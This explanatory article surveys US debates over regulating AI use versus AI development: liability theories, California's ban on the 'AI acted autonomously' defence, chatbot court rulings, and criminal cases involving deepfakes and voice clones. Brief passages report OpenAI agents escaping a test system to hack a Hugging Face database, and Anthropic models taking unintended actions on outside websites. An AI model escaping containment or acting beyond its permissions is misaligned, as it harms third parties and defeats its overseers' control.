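# Regulating Harmful Uses of AI Instead of AI Development: Existing Law, Liability and Enforcement

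## What the position claims and who holds it

Under use-based regulation, lawmakers and enforcers target what people and companies do with AI and leave the building of AI models largely alone. The usual alternative, development regulation, imposes duties such as testing, reporting or licensing on those who train models, whether or not harm has occurred. In the United States, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued for the use-based approach since at least January 2025. In the autumn of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a related argument but differed from a16z on who should pay when something goes wrong.

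### One fraud, three possible defendants

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the parties. A man copies thirty seconds of a student's speech from an online video, uploads the clip to a voice-cloning service, and uses the cloned voice to call the student's grandmother. She hears what sounds like her grandson saying that he has crashed a car and needs $9,000 for bail, and she sends the money.

The man is the user, the person who gives an AI system its instructions. The cloning service belongs to a small company that sells synthetic voice-overs to video makers. That company is the deployer, the business that uses an AI system in its own product. It rents the speech model from a larger firm, which is the developer because it trained the model. One business can be both deployer and developer, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT on models it trained itself.

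A prosecutor, acting for the state, can charge the man with fraud. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including the mental element, here his intent to deceive the grandmother out of her money. A conviction can put him in prison, but she gets her $9,000 back only if the court orders repayment and he still has the money.

A regulator would more likely look at the voice company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, and state attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, enforce broad laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. They only have to show that a violation is more likely than not, and they usually don't have to prove that anyone at the company meant harm. They usually seek an order requiring the company to change how it operates, and sometimes to pay money as well.

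The grandmother can also sue, under the same lower standard of proof. Her claim against the man is simple if he can be found. To sue either company, she needs a legal basis for holding it liable for a stranger's crime. She might allege negligence, which means that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. She might also try product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products, although courts often refuse such claims when the only loss is money. Strict liability would favour her most, because the care a company took would make no difference. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is liable in many jurisdictions for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

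All of these cases come after the harm. A legislature can also impose duties that bind beforehand, and a company that ignores one breaks the law even if no grandmother ever loses a dollar. When a rule applies and whom it applies to are separate choices:

| | Duty before any harm | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| User | A ban on cloning a voice without its owner's consent | Prosecution for fraud |
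| Deployer | A duty to check consent before producing a clone | A suit by an attorney general or the victim over lax checks |
| Developer | A duty to test the speech model and report the results before release | A suit alleging that the model was defective or carelessly released |

People who say "regulate use" agree that developers should not have to test and report on their models before release, and that someone who uses AI to commit phone fraud should go to prison. They differ on the rest of the table, often without saying so.

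### The four claims

Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), set out the position in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), as state legislatures and a new Congress convened. He starts from history, observing that no single law governs how manufacturers build computers, yet a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. The firm later made this argument the first of nine pillars in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, under the heading "Punish harmful uses of AI". The firm invests in AI companies, and duties on model builders would raise those companies' costs. That is a good reason to check the argument, but not to think it wrong. The position consists of four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

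One claim is that existing law already covers most harmful conduct. Perault writes that there are "no exceptions in the law for AI" and points to statutes on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and unfair or deceptive practices. He is plainly right about the man on the telephone, since taking money by deception is fraud whatever produces the voice. The trade group NetChoice makes the same case in a one-page table. It assigns bias in hiring, lending and housing to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and state offices, deceptive marketing to the FTC and financial regulators, and deepfake images to civil suits and state revenge-porn laws. But a list of agencies is weak evidence that any of them could win a case. NetChoice assigns bias in policing and sentencing to the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges and has no authority over a police force.

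The position also holds that using AI is no excuse for breaking the law. In the roadmap's words, AI is not a "get out of jail free" card. A company whose hiring tool discriminates should face civil rights law just as it would if a manager had discriminated. California has already written a version of this rule into its civil law. The firm would still let defendants use every ordinary defence, and in negligence cases it would have judges take account of good-faith safeguards, measured against best practice for the defendant's industry and company size. Under that test, the small voice company could have a good defence against the grandmother's claim with fewer safeguards than a very large company would need. Prosecutors would also still have to prove the mental element of a crime, which is easy when a man reads out a script he wrote and much harder when an AI agent commits the act and nobody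 intended it.

Then there is enforcement, where a16z locates the real shortage. The roadmap makes three requests of government:

- Congress should provide expressly that criminal codes, civil rights statutes, consumer-protection law and antitrust law apply to cases involving AI.
- The Justice Department and other enforcement agencies should map how those laws work in AI cases, identify the gaps and recommend targeted fixes.
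- Agencies should receive the budget, headcount and technical expertise to bring the cases.

Perault had already written that prosecutors might need technical training and agencies might need better ways to share information. The three requests are not equally important. If existing law already applies to AI, a statute confirming this would do little more than settle some arguments in court. The request for a mapping exercise implies that existing law fits AI imperfectly and that nobody yet knows by how much. More money and staff would change the outcome in the voice-clone case, where the statute is old and clear and the difficulty is that the caller used a false name and may live abroad.

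The last claim is that rules on development burden small firms without protecting victims. Perault objects to laws that classify models by the mathematics used to create them and then add layers of compliance requirements. A large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on that work and a startup cannot, so the rules would give large companies another advantage over what the firm calls "Little Tech". He also argues that the paperwork these rules require of developers does not change whether the man who defrauded the grandmother is liable.

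Perault supports this with two analogies. The first is that if someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law holds the attacker responsible, and lawmakers do not create a separate regime to dictate how manufacturers make hammers. The second is the internet. He writes that a 1992 federal act helped the network grow without placing burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol by which computers exchange data, and that the protocols behind websites and email were equally free of regulatory duties. Legislators regulated the layer that people use directly, such as browsers and websites. Both analogies depend on the assumption that an AI model resembles a hammer or a protocol, which is open to question for a model that can write working attack code.

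The arguments about cost and benefit are independent, since a testing rule might burden startups heavily and still prevent some frauds, or exempt small firms and prevent none. The firm also supports some duties on developers. Its roadmap proposes that developers of base models disclose each model's maker, release date, the period its training data covers, intended uses, languages and terms of use, with an exemption for less powerful models. It also suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological attacks. The firm's disagreement with supporters of development regulation is therefore partly one of degree.

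### Earlier versions

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, raised the idea of relying on courts instead of an agency at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. He said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. Hawley answered that the threat of litigation was a powerful tool. Marcus reprints the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) and notes that Hawley has since come to favour both liability and regulation.

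Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued that a model's creator can no more guarantee harmless use than the maker of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. In the same statement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in April 2024, Howard said regulators should concentrate on applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. He also opposed placing liability on the creators of general-purpose tools, because only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could then afford to make them (Willison 2024). His proposal is wider in one respect than Perault's, which emphasises enforcing existing laws. Regulating AI in a hospital could well mean imposing duties on the hospital before any patient is harmed.

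Governor Gavin Newsom of California made the best-known official statement of the argument in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and scale, regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Supporters of use-based regulation can cite much of the message, but not his statement that California must not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The $100 million threshold also counts against the claim about small firms, since hardly any startup was spending that much on a single model. Opponents of the bill, including a16z, replied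 that startups build on large models published by other companies, and that fear of liability might stop those companies from publishing them.

### From punishing users to suing developers

The argument shifted in September 2026 because of a request from the AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk backed the plan. Rivals who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the federal government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

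Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's council of science advisers, answered within days. He wrote that the companies were the frontier and were free to slow down whenever they liked. He rejected suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he rejected replacing product liability with an approval process. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, summarizes Sacks's position as letting product liability and market pressure discipline the companies, and adds that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, an interview from the same month, Sacks said of the fears about AI that "this is becoming a panic".

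Bessent took the same position before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. He testified that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", and that Congress should not give the laboratories the liability exemption they were asking for. A week later he repeated the charge on television. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he called the exemption a "liability shield" and described it as good business for the companies and bad business for the American people.

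The charge confuses antitrust liability, which applies to companies that conspire with their competitors, with liability for harm, which the grandmother would rely on. Amodei's waiver, in the words Bracken quotes, concerned conversations between companies and would not have taken away the claim of anyone injured by an AI system. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the industry as asking Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption, which goes well beyond Amodei's "narrow" one but is still an exemption from antitrust law. The companies had some reason to worry, since by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' own public statements.

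Bessent's phrase does fit an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that OpenAI was backing in April 2026. The bill would free developers of the most advanced models from liability if the models caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, whose chief executive set off the September dispute, opposed the bill.

Bessent's principle and Perault's rule also hold different people responsible. In the voice-clone case, under Perault's rule, the police would pursue the caller. Under Bessent's principle, taken literally, the grandmother could collect from the firm that trained the speech model, even though it has never heard of her or the caller. Both men could use the slogan "Regulate use, not development", because both reject approval before release, but for a developer their positions are nearly opposite. If only users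 are liable for misuse, the developer owes nothing for a stranger's crime, but if developers are liable for what their models make possible, it may owe damages for thousands of such crimes, and the amount will influence how it builds its next model.

That puts Bessent at odds with Howard, who opposed this kind of liability. The argument a16z makes about small firms also counts against the administration's version of the position, because open-ended exposure to lawsuits is another cost that a large company can bear and a startup may not survive. Kahn similarly worries that strict liability could curtail the development of open-source AI. The position a16z takes is between Bessent's and Howard's. In the roadmap, the firm would let injured people continue to bring claims in state courts, but its request that judges weigh safeguards by company size makes sense only under negligence, since safeguards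 would be irrelevant under strict liability.

Developer liability covers cases that punishing users cannot. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke out of the test system and hacked into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no criminal user had told them to. Bessent called the incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". It is natural to hold a developer responsible in this way, but the story of the man with the hammer has no equivalent.

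Marcus accepts that developers should pay for the damage they cause, but denies that this is a reason not to regulate them, pointing out that aviation has both liability and regulation. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who lists cars, drugs and financial services as other industries with government standards, verification and incident reporting as well as liability. This limited objection seems sound. Someone can believe that existing law covers most harms, that AI is no excuse and that enforcers need more staff, and still want developers to test their models before release. The position's only argument against development rules is its claim that they burden small firms without protecting victims.

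In October the administration did not quite follow its own argument. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to mandating anything from the AI laboratories. A standing duty to report incidents is a modest form of development regulation, though the task force named no statute and no penalty. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that legal experts doubted existing cybersecurity and product liability law was strong enough for the purpose. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told her that it "remains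 unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do.

Some members of Congress have concluded that existing law is not enough. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Under her draft, a developer would be liable for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc,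 2026). Both bills would hold developers liable, as Bessent and Sacks want, but through new legislation that the two men say is unnecessary.

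## The rule that AI is no excuse

The autonomy defence is the argument that a defendant is not responsible for a harm because the AI caused it on its own. California has barred this argument in civil cases since 1 January 2026, under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which began as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316). Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024. Hardly anyone defends the autonomy defence, and even the trade groups that fought AB 316 accepted the bill's purpose. They disagreed with its supporters about how many other arguments defendants would also lose.

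### California's section 1714.46

The section has three subdivisions and fewer than 150 words. Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Under the definition, such a system "varies in its level of autonomy", so a plaintiff does not have to show that the AI was especially independent.

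Subdivision (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In the voice-clone case, the rule covers the developer, the deployer and the caller. The law firm Baker Botts points out that it also covers a business that bought an AI tool from a vendor and has little idea how the model works. The rule applies only in civil lawsuits, so it doesn't help prosecutors in criminal cases.

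The excuse might have worked because a careless defendant can sometimes escape liability if an independent event came between the carelessness and the injury. Legislative staff feared that companies would present an AI's behaviour as such an event. *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the California Assembly's analysis of the amended AB 316, gives the example of a software company that skips recommended safety tests on a navigation system. A car using the system meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can prove that the company skipped the tests, but the company might argue that the AI's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause, a defence that AB 316 bars.

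Subdivision (c) still allows a defendant to present any other affirmative defence, evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". Causation is whether the defendant's conduct brought about the harm, and foreseeability is whether a reasonable company would have anticipated harm of that kind. The fault of others can reduce what the defendant pays, so the navigation company could argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override. The drafting is a little loose in treating causation as an affirmative defence, since the plaintiff has to prove causation and nothing in the section shifts that burden.

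Until legislators added subdivision (c) on 2 September 2025, the bill contained only the definition and the ban. TechNet (a network of technology executives) and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed that version in a joint letter, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They understood the wish to stop defendants from blaming AI, but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of other parties. The committee's staff replied that the bill removed one argument and left defendants free to rebut every part of the plaintiff's case. The amendment wrote that reply into the law and named the same three subjects as the letter.

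The Assembly's analysis of the amended bill still included TechNet's objection that the bill would "risk imposing a strict liability" for any harm associated with AI and would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, diligent design and user error. This was a fair objection to the earlier text but does not apply to the final one, because subdivision (c) mentions foreseeability, a user's error counts as the fault of another person, and a company that designed its product with care can still deny that it was negligent. TechNet also objected that the bill gives courts no method for dividing blame among several companies, which remains true.

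Supporters argued mainly that courts would take too long to settle the question on their own. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, one of the bill's two sponsors, wrote that courts took 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability law as a corner store. It did not want to wait as long for an answer on AI. Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called the bill a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which also supported the bill, told the Senate committee that the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their cases, and that the group would have liked a law that did.

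The amended bill passed 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed this bill on 13 October 2025.

### Utah's version and the proposals of 2026

The Utah Legislature acted first, with its *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024. Under this law, a defendant cannot use as a defense that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or "was used in furtherance of the violation". This wording is broader than California's because it also rules out the excuse when a person used AI as an ordinary tool and nobody claims that it acted alone.

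The Utah rule's reach is much narrower, however. It applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so a patient suing over an AI's wrong diagnosis could not use it. It also covers only generative AI, which the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) currently defines as a system "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". An AI agent that changes bookings or moves money without talking to anyone may well fall outside that definition.

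Utah's 2024 act also has a criminal provision, which AB 316 lacks. A person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the help of generative AI, or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause the AI to commit it. The Utah Code's *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the provision is still in force. It works well against a fraudster who instructs an AI, but it doesn't solve the problem of proving intent when an AI agent acted alone.

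The Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, extended the idea to defamation. A defendant cannot answer a claim of libel or slander by pointing out that AI created the content. But the claimant must notify the publisher before suing, and can recover only actual damages if the publisher removes the content within ten days.

Other states tried to go further than California and mostly failed. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows five states, lists three relevant bills as dead by 3 August:

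- Illinois SB 3368 would have stopped a business from disclaiming liability when its chatbot gave misleading information that caused a loss.
- New York A 222A would have made businesses liable for inaccurate information from their chatbots.
- Massachusetts S 264 would have given a conversation with a company's chatbot the same legal force as one with an employee.

The Massachusetts bill would have settled whether a chatbot's promise binds the company, a question AB 316 does not address.

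Missouri came closer to adopting a much harsher rule. FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence* records that the state Senate passed SB 1012 on 6 May 2026 and that a House committee voted against it six days later. The bill would have treated AI systems as products for liability purposes and barred companies from citing the ethical training of their models as a defence. NetChoice (2026) told the committee that a company investing in safety would then be no better off than one that did nothing. This is somewhat overstated, since a safer model should injure fewer people and lead to fewer lawsuits. Still, a court needs evidence of precautions to decide whether a company was careless, and AB 316 allows that evidence.

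A separate Missouri bill, HB 1746, would hold an AI's owner or user responsible for harm it causes and make the developer liable only for negligence or a defect, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives. AB 316 applies equally to owners, users and developers.

The federal government has no comparable statute, only a 2023 statement in which the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the FTC declared that existing laws apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". The *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues) also repeats the Bureau's warning to lenders that they cannot defend an unlawful credit decision by calling the technology too complex, opaque or new.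 This warning usefully complements AB 316, because companies probably claim not to know why a system did something more often than they claim it acted alone. But according to a note at the end, the document creates no rights or obligations and cannot be enforced. It records how four officials interpreted the law, and their successors can interpret it differently.

### Two rulings on chatbots

The best-known attempt at the autonomy defence comes from Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight to Toronto. According to the chatbot, he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund, and he claimed C$880 at British Columbia's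 online small-claims tribunal.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase made the case famous, and news reports and later the California Senate committee attributed it to the airline. The difference matters a little because the airline's argument also covered human employees, so it did not depend on the chatbot's autonomy and would have been just as weak if a clerk had given the wrong answer.

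Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline carelessly gave a customer false information and the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. He thought customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

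The tribunal decided that a company is responsible for what its own customer-service chatbot tells a customer, but it decided little about AI. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the chatbot may not have used AI. The airline also mentioned contract terms that might have protected it but failed to submit them, so another company that submits such terms could still try that defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal academics, Hedley (2024) described the ruling as a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially".

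A Chinese court examined the question much more closely and found for the company. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist and, when he objected, generated an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong. After he produced the university's admissions information, its reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报.

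The court held that an AI is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, either for itself or as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to express its own intention and had never indicated that it would be bound by whatever the model generated. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a promise that the software had produced more or less at random.

His remaining claim was that the false information had wronged him. The judges treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, and so required proof of fault. They asked whether the company had met three duties: to screen out illegal content, to warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and to use the accuracy measures common in the industry. The company had posted warnings on the welcome page and in the chat window, and its system looked up source material before answering. The court found this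 to be reasonable care. Liang also had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or lost any money. The court rejected his claim, and neither side appealed.

The two cases are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Neither tribunal accepted that the AI was the responsible party. Moffatt had asked an airline about its own fares and could prove what the answer cost him, while Liang had asked a general chatbot about an unrelated university and could not prove any loss. The Hangzhou ruling therefore leaves open what happens when a shop's chatbot promises a discount on the shop's own goods, because the shop may well be using the chatbot to express its intentions. It also leaves open cases of serious injury. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) raises the question of what extra precautions a provider would owe if a false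 answer led to a user's death.

Even if the law bans the excuse, an AI's unpredictability may still help a defendant. The Hangzhou court preferred fault to strict liability partly because providers cannot adequately foresee or control what their models generate. That unpredictability did not excuse the company outright, but it helped set a standard of care that the company could meet.

### A false debt notice

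The same thing could happen under AB 316. Suppose a furniture shop in Sacramento uses an AI agent to match payments to accounts and chase late ones. The agent mixes up two customers with the same surname and emails one of them to demand $1,800 for a sofa she never ordered. No employee sees the email. She pays in a panic, her rent payment bounces, and her bank and landlord charge her $350. The shop refunds the $1,800 but refuses to cover the charges, so she sues, alleging that it carelessly sent her a false demand.

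The shop loses these arguments:

- The agent wrote and sent the demand by itself, so the shop did not cause the loss.
- The agent's error was an independent event that broke the link between the shop's conduct and the loss.
- The agent should bear a share of the blame. Subdivision (c) does allow evidence against another "person or entity", but a court that counted the agent as an entity would be letting the barred excuse back in.

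It keeps these:

- Her account was already overdrawn, and the rent would have bounced anyway.
- The agent had handled 40,000 accounts, many with duplicate names, and nothing suggested that it would make this mistake.
- The shop took reasonable care, because it tested the agent and an employee checked a sample of demands every day.
- The software vendor changed the matching feature overnight without telling the shop, or the customer ignored a line in the email inviting her to dispute the debt.

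The argument about the 40,000 accounts is the difficult one. The shop may argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, since that concerns foreseeability, but this is very close to the barred argument that the agent acted on its own. Both would rely on much of the same evidence, such as logs showing that the agent departed from its instructions. A court could admit the logs and tell the jury to consider only whether a reasonable shop would have anticipated such an error. The shop would probably lose the point anyway, since anyone who lets software send demands for money can anticipate that some will go to the wrong person.

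The shop might have a stronger defense in Utah. The state's list of deceptive practices includes billing a person for something she never ordered, but only if the supplier does so "knowingly or intentionally". If the agent met Utah's definition of generative AI, the shop could not blame it, but could still point out that nobody there knew about the email.

### Whether the rule changes outcomes

There is a good case that AB 316 restates existing law. The Senate committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and the Assembly's staff wrote that the defence "has not been legally tested". Companies facing AI claims had relied instead on free speech, on the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for other people's content, or on gaps in the plaintiff's proof. Baker Botts considers the autonomy defence "always legally questionable"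 and expects courts would have rejected it without a statute. Rivers did so in one paragraph. Because subdivision (c) preserves arguments about foreseeability, a competent lawyer can often use the same facts to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The case that AB 316 makes a real change depends on AI agents becoming less like ordinary tools. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, a company could say with some truth that its software had done something nobody asked for. A court might then have compared the agent to a stranger whose deliberate act relieves a careless defendant of liability. AB 316 rules out that comparison before any California court has adopted it. It also gives plaintiffs a reason to ask a judge to strike the argument early, which saves money and may lead to a settlement. The Senate Appropriations Committee, quoted in the Assembly's analysis, thought the bill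 might raise plaintiffs' chances of winning and encourage more of them to sue, though it could not estimate how many.

The first view seems right for everyday errors like the debt notice. The rule could decide a case where the plaintiff has proved carelessness and the harm was of a foreseeable kind, but the agent acted so strangely that a jury might blame it alone. Such cases are probably rare now but may become more common as companies give agents more freedom. If the plaintiff cannot prove carelessness, AB 316 makes no difference to a negligence claim.

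Most negligence cases will therefore depend on the defendant's precautions, so Baker Botts advises companies to keep testing records, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight. AB 316 is compatible with a16z's proposal that judges weigh good-faith safeguards, but a16z's allowance for company size is harder to accept. The customer in Sacramento is $350 short whether the demand came from one shop or a national chain, and leniency toward small companies would leave her with the loss when a shop could not afford precautions.

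## Prosecuting people who commit crimes with AI

California's ban on the autonomy defence applies only in civil suits, but prosecutors rarely need one, because a person who tells an AI system to commit a crime has made the choice that criminal law punishes. The usual difficulty is showing that the person's conduct fits the legal definition of an offence. A court cannot convict someone of conduct that the legislature never made criminal, however harmful, and many offences predate the ability to generate a voice or a photograph from typed instructions.

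### Act, mental element and result

To convict someone of an offence, a prosecutor has to prove an act, usually a mental element, and sometimes a result. In the voice-clone case, the natural federal charge is wire fraud. The act is making a call or sending an electronic message across state or national borders as part of a scheme to get money by deception, and the mental element is intent to defraud. The offence doesn't depend on how the man produced the voice. It also requires no result, so he would be guilty even if the grandmother had hung up.

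Many American criminal codes use four levels of mental element, which they take from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Suppose the caller needs somebody else's bank account to receive the $9,000:

- Purpose: the caller himself wants to deceive the grandmother.
- Knowledge: a friend lends him an account and knows that the money comes from fraud, though she gains nothing from it.
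- Recklessness: a friend realises there is a serious risk that the money is stolen and lends the account anyway.
- Negligence: a friend never notices a risk that any reasonable person would have noticed. This is seldom enough for a serious crime.

AI can make a defendant's purpose easier to prove, because a prompt records what the user wanted. But investigators have to obtain the prompt and link it to the defendant.

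Extortion and harassment laws also tend to cover crimes committed with AI without needing changes. In *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck describes the case of James Strahler, an Ohio man who sent former girlfriends and their mothers a mixture of real and AI-generated sexual images. According to the criminal complaint, he told some of the women that he would send the fakes to their friends and families unless they gave him real ones. This kind of threat can be extortion whether or not the picture is genuine, since the offence is using a threat to obtain something. The federal cyberstalking statute covers repeated acts that are meant to harass or intimidate and that cause substantial emotional distress, regardless of how the offender made the material. Strahler pleaded guilty to two counts of cyberstalking.

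### Offences that assume a real photograph, victim or speaker

Laws about images are more likely to miss new uses of AI because they often define the crime by the image itself. In Colorado, prosecutors accused a young teenager of using a generative AI tool to combine photographs of three classmates' faces and clothed bodies with computer-generated nudity. The state's Supreme Court held in October 2025 that the child pornography law in force at the time of the conduct did not cover this, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025) recounts. Colorado's legislators had already amended the law, but the amendment could not apply to this case because the US Constitution forbids applying a new criminal law to earlier conduct.

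An offence may also be written with a human speaker in mind. Federal law punishes anyone who "falsely assumes or pretends to be" a federal officer and acts in that role. According to the findings in U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a bill before the House of Representatives, somebody used AI in July 2025 to phone three foreign ministers and two American politicians in the voice of Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. A defendant in such a case could argue that the software did the pretending, but that would probably fail, since a person who plays a recording over the phone is responsible for the call. The bill would settle the point by adding the words "including with the use of artificial intelligence".

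### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice like President Biden's. It used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and urged them to save their vote for November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging it. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, though the Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

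The state's attorney general opened an investigation the day after the calls, and four months later the New Hampshire Department of Justice announced the charges in *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). Kramer eventually stood trial on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. To prove voter suppression, prosecutors had to show that he had knowingly tried to deter people from voting by deceiving them.

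Kramer told the jury that he had meant the calls as a warning about the dangers of AI. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply to the January primary because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, making it a straw poll. They disputed the impersonation charges by pointing out that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden had stayed off the ballot (supporters wrote his name in). The jury found Kramer not guilty on every charge (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

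The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, had already fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that he had made the calls appear to come from a prominent local Democrat. Lingo Telecom, which carried them, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC did not have to persuade a jury or prove anything beyond reasonable doubt, and the caller ID violation did not depend on whether the election counted.

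Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them. But neither side disputed the use of AI, and Kramer could have raised the same defences if he had hired an impressionist. The acquittal is therefore poor evidence that election law cannot deal with AI. It does weaken the argument that the law covers a harm whenever relevant statutes exist, because New Hampshire failed to convict Kramer under two statutes that seemed to fit, even though he admitted what he had done.

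### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had apparently sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home in Wisconsin. They allege that he had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can run on a personal computer, to make hundreds of such images. The government concedes that none of the images in the charges shows a real child.

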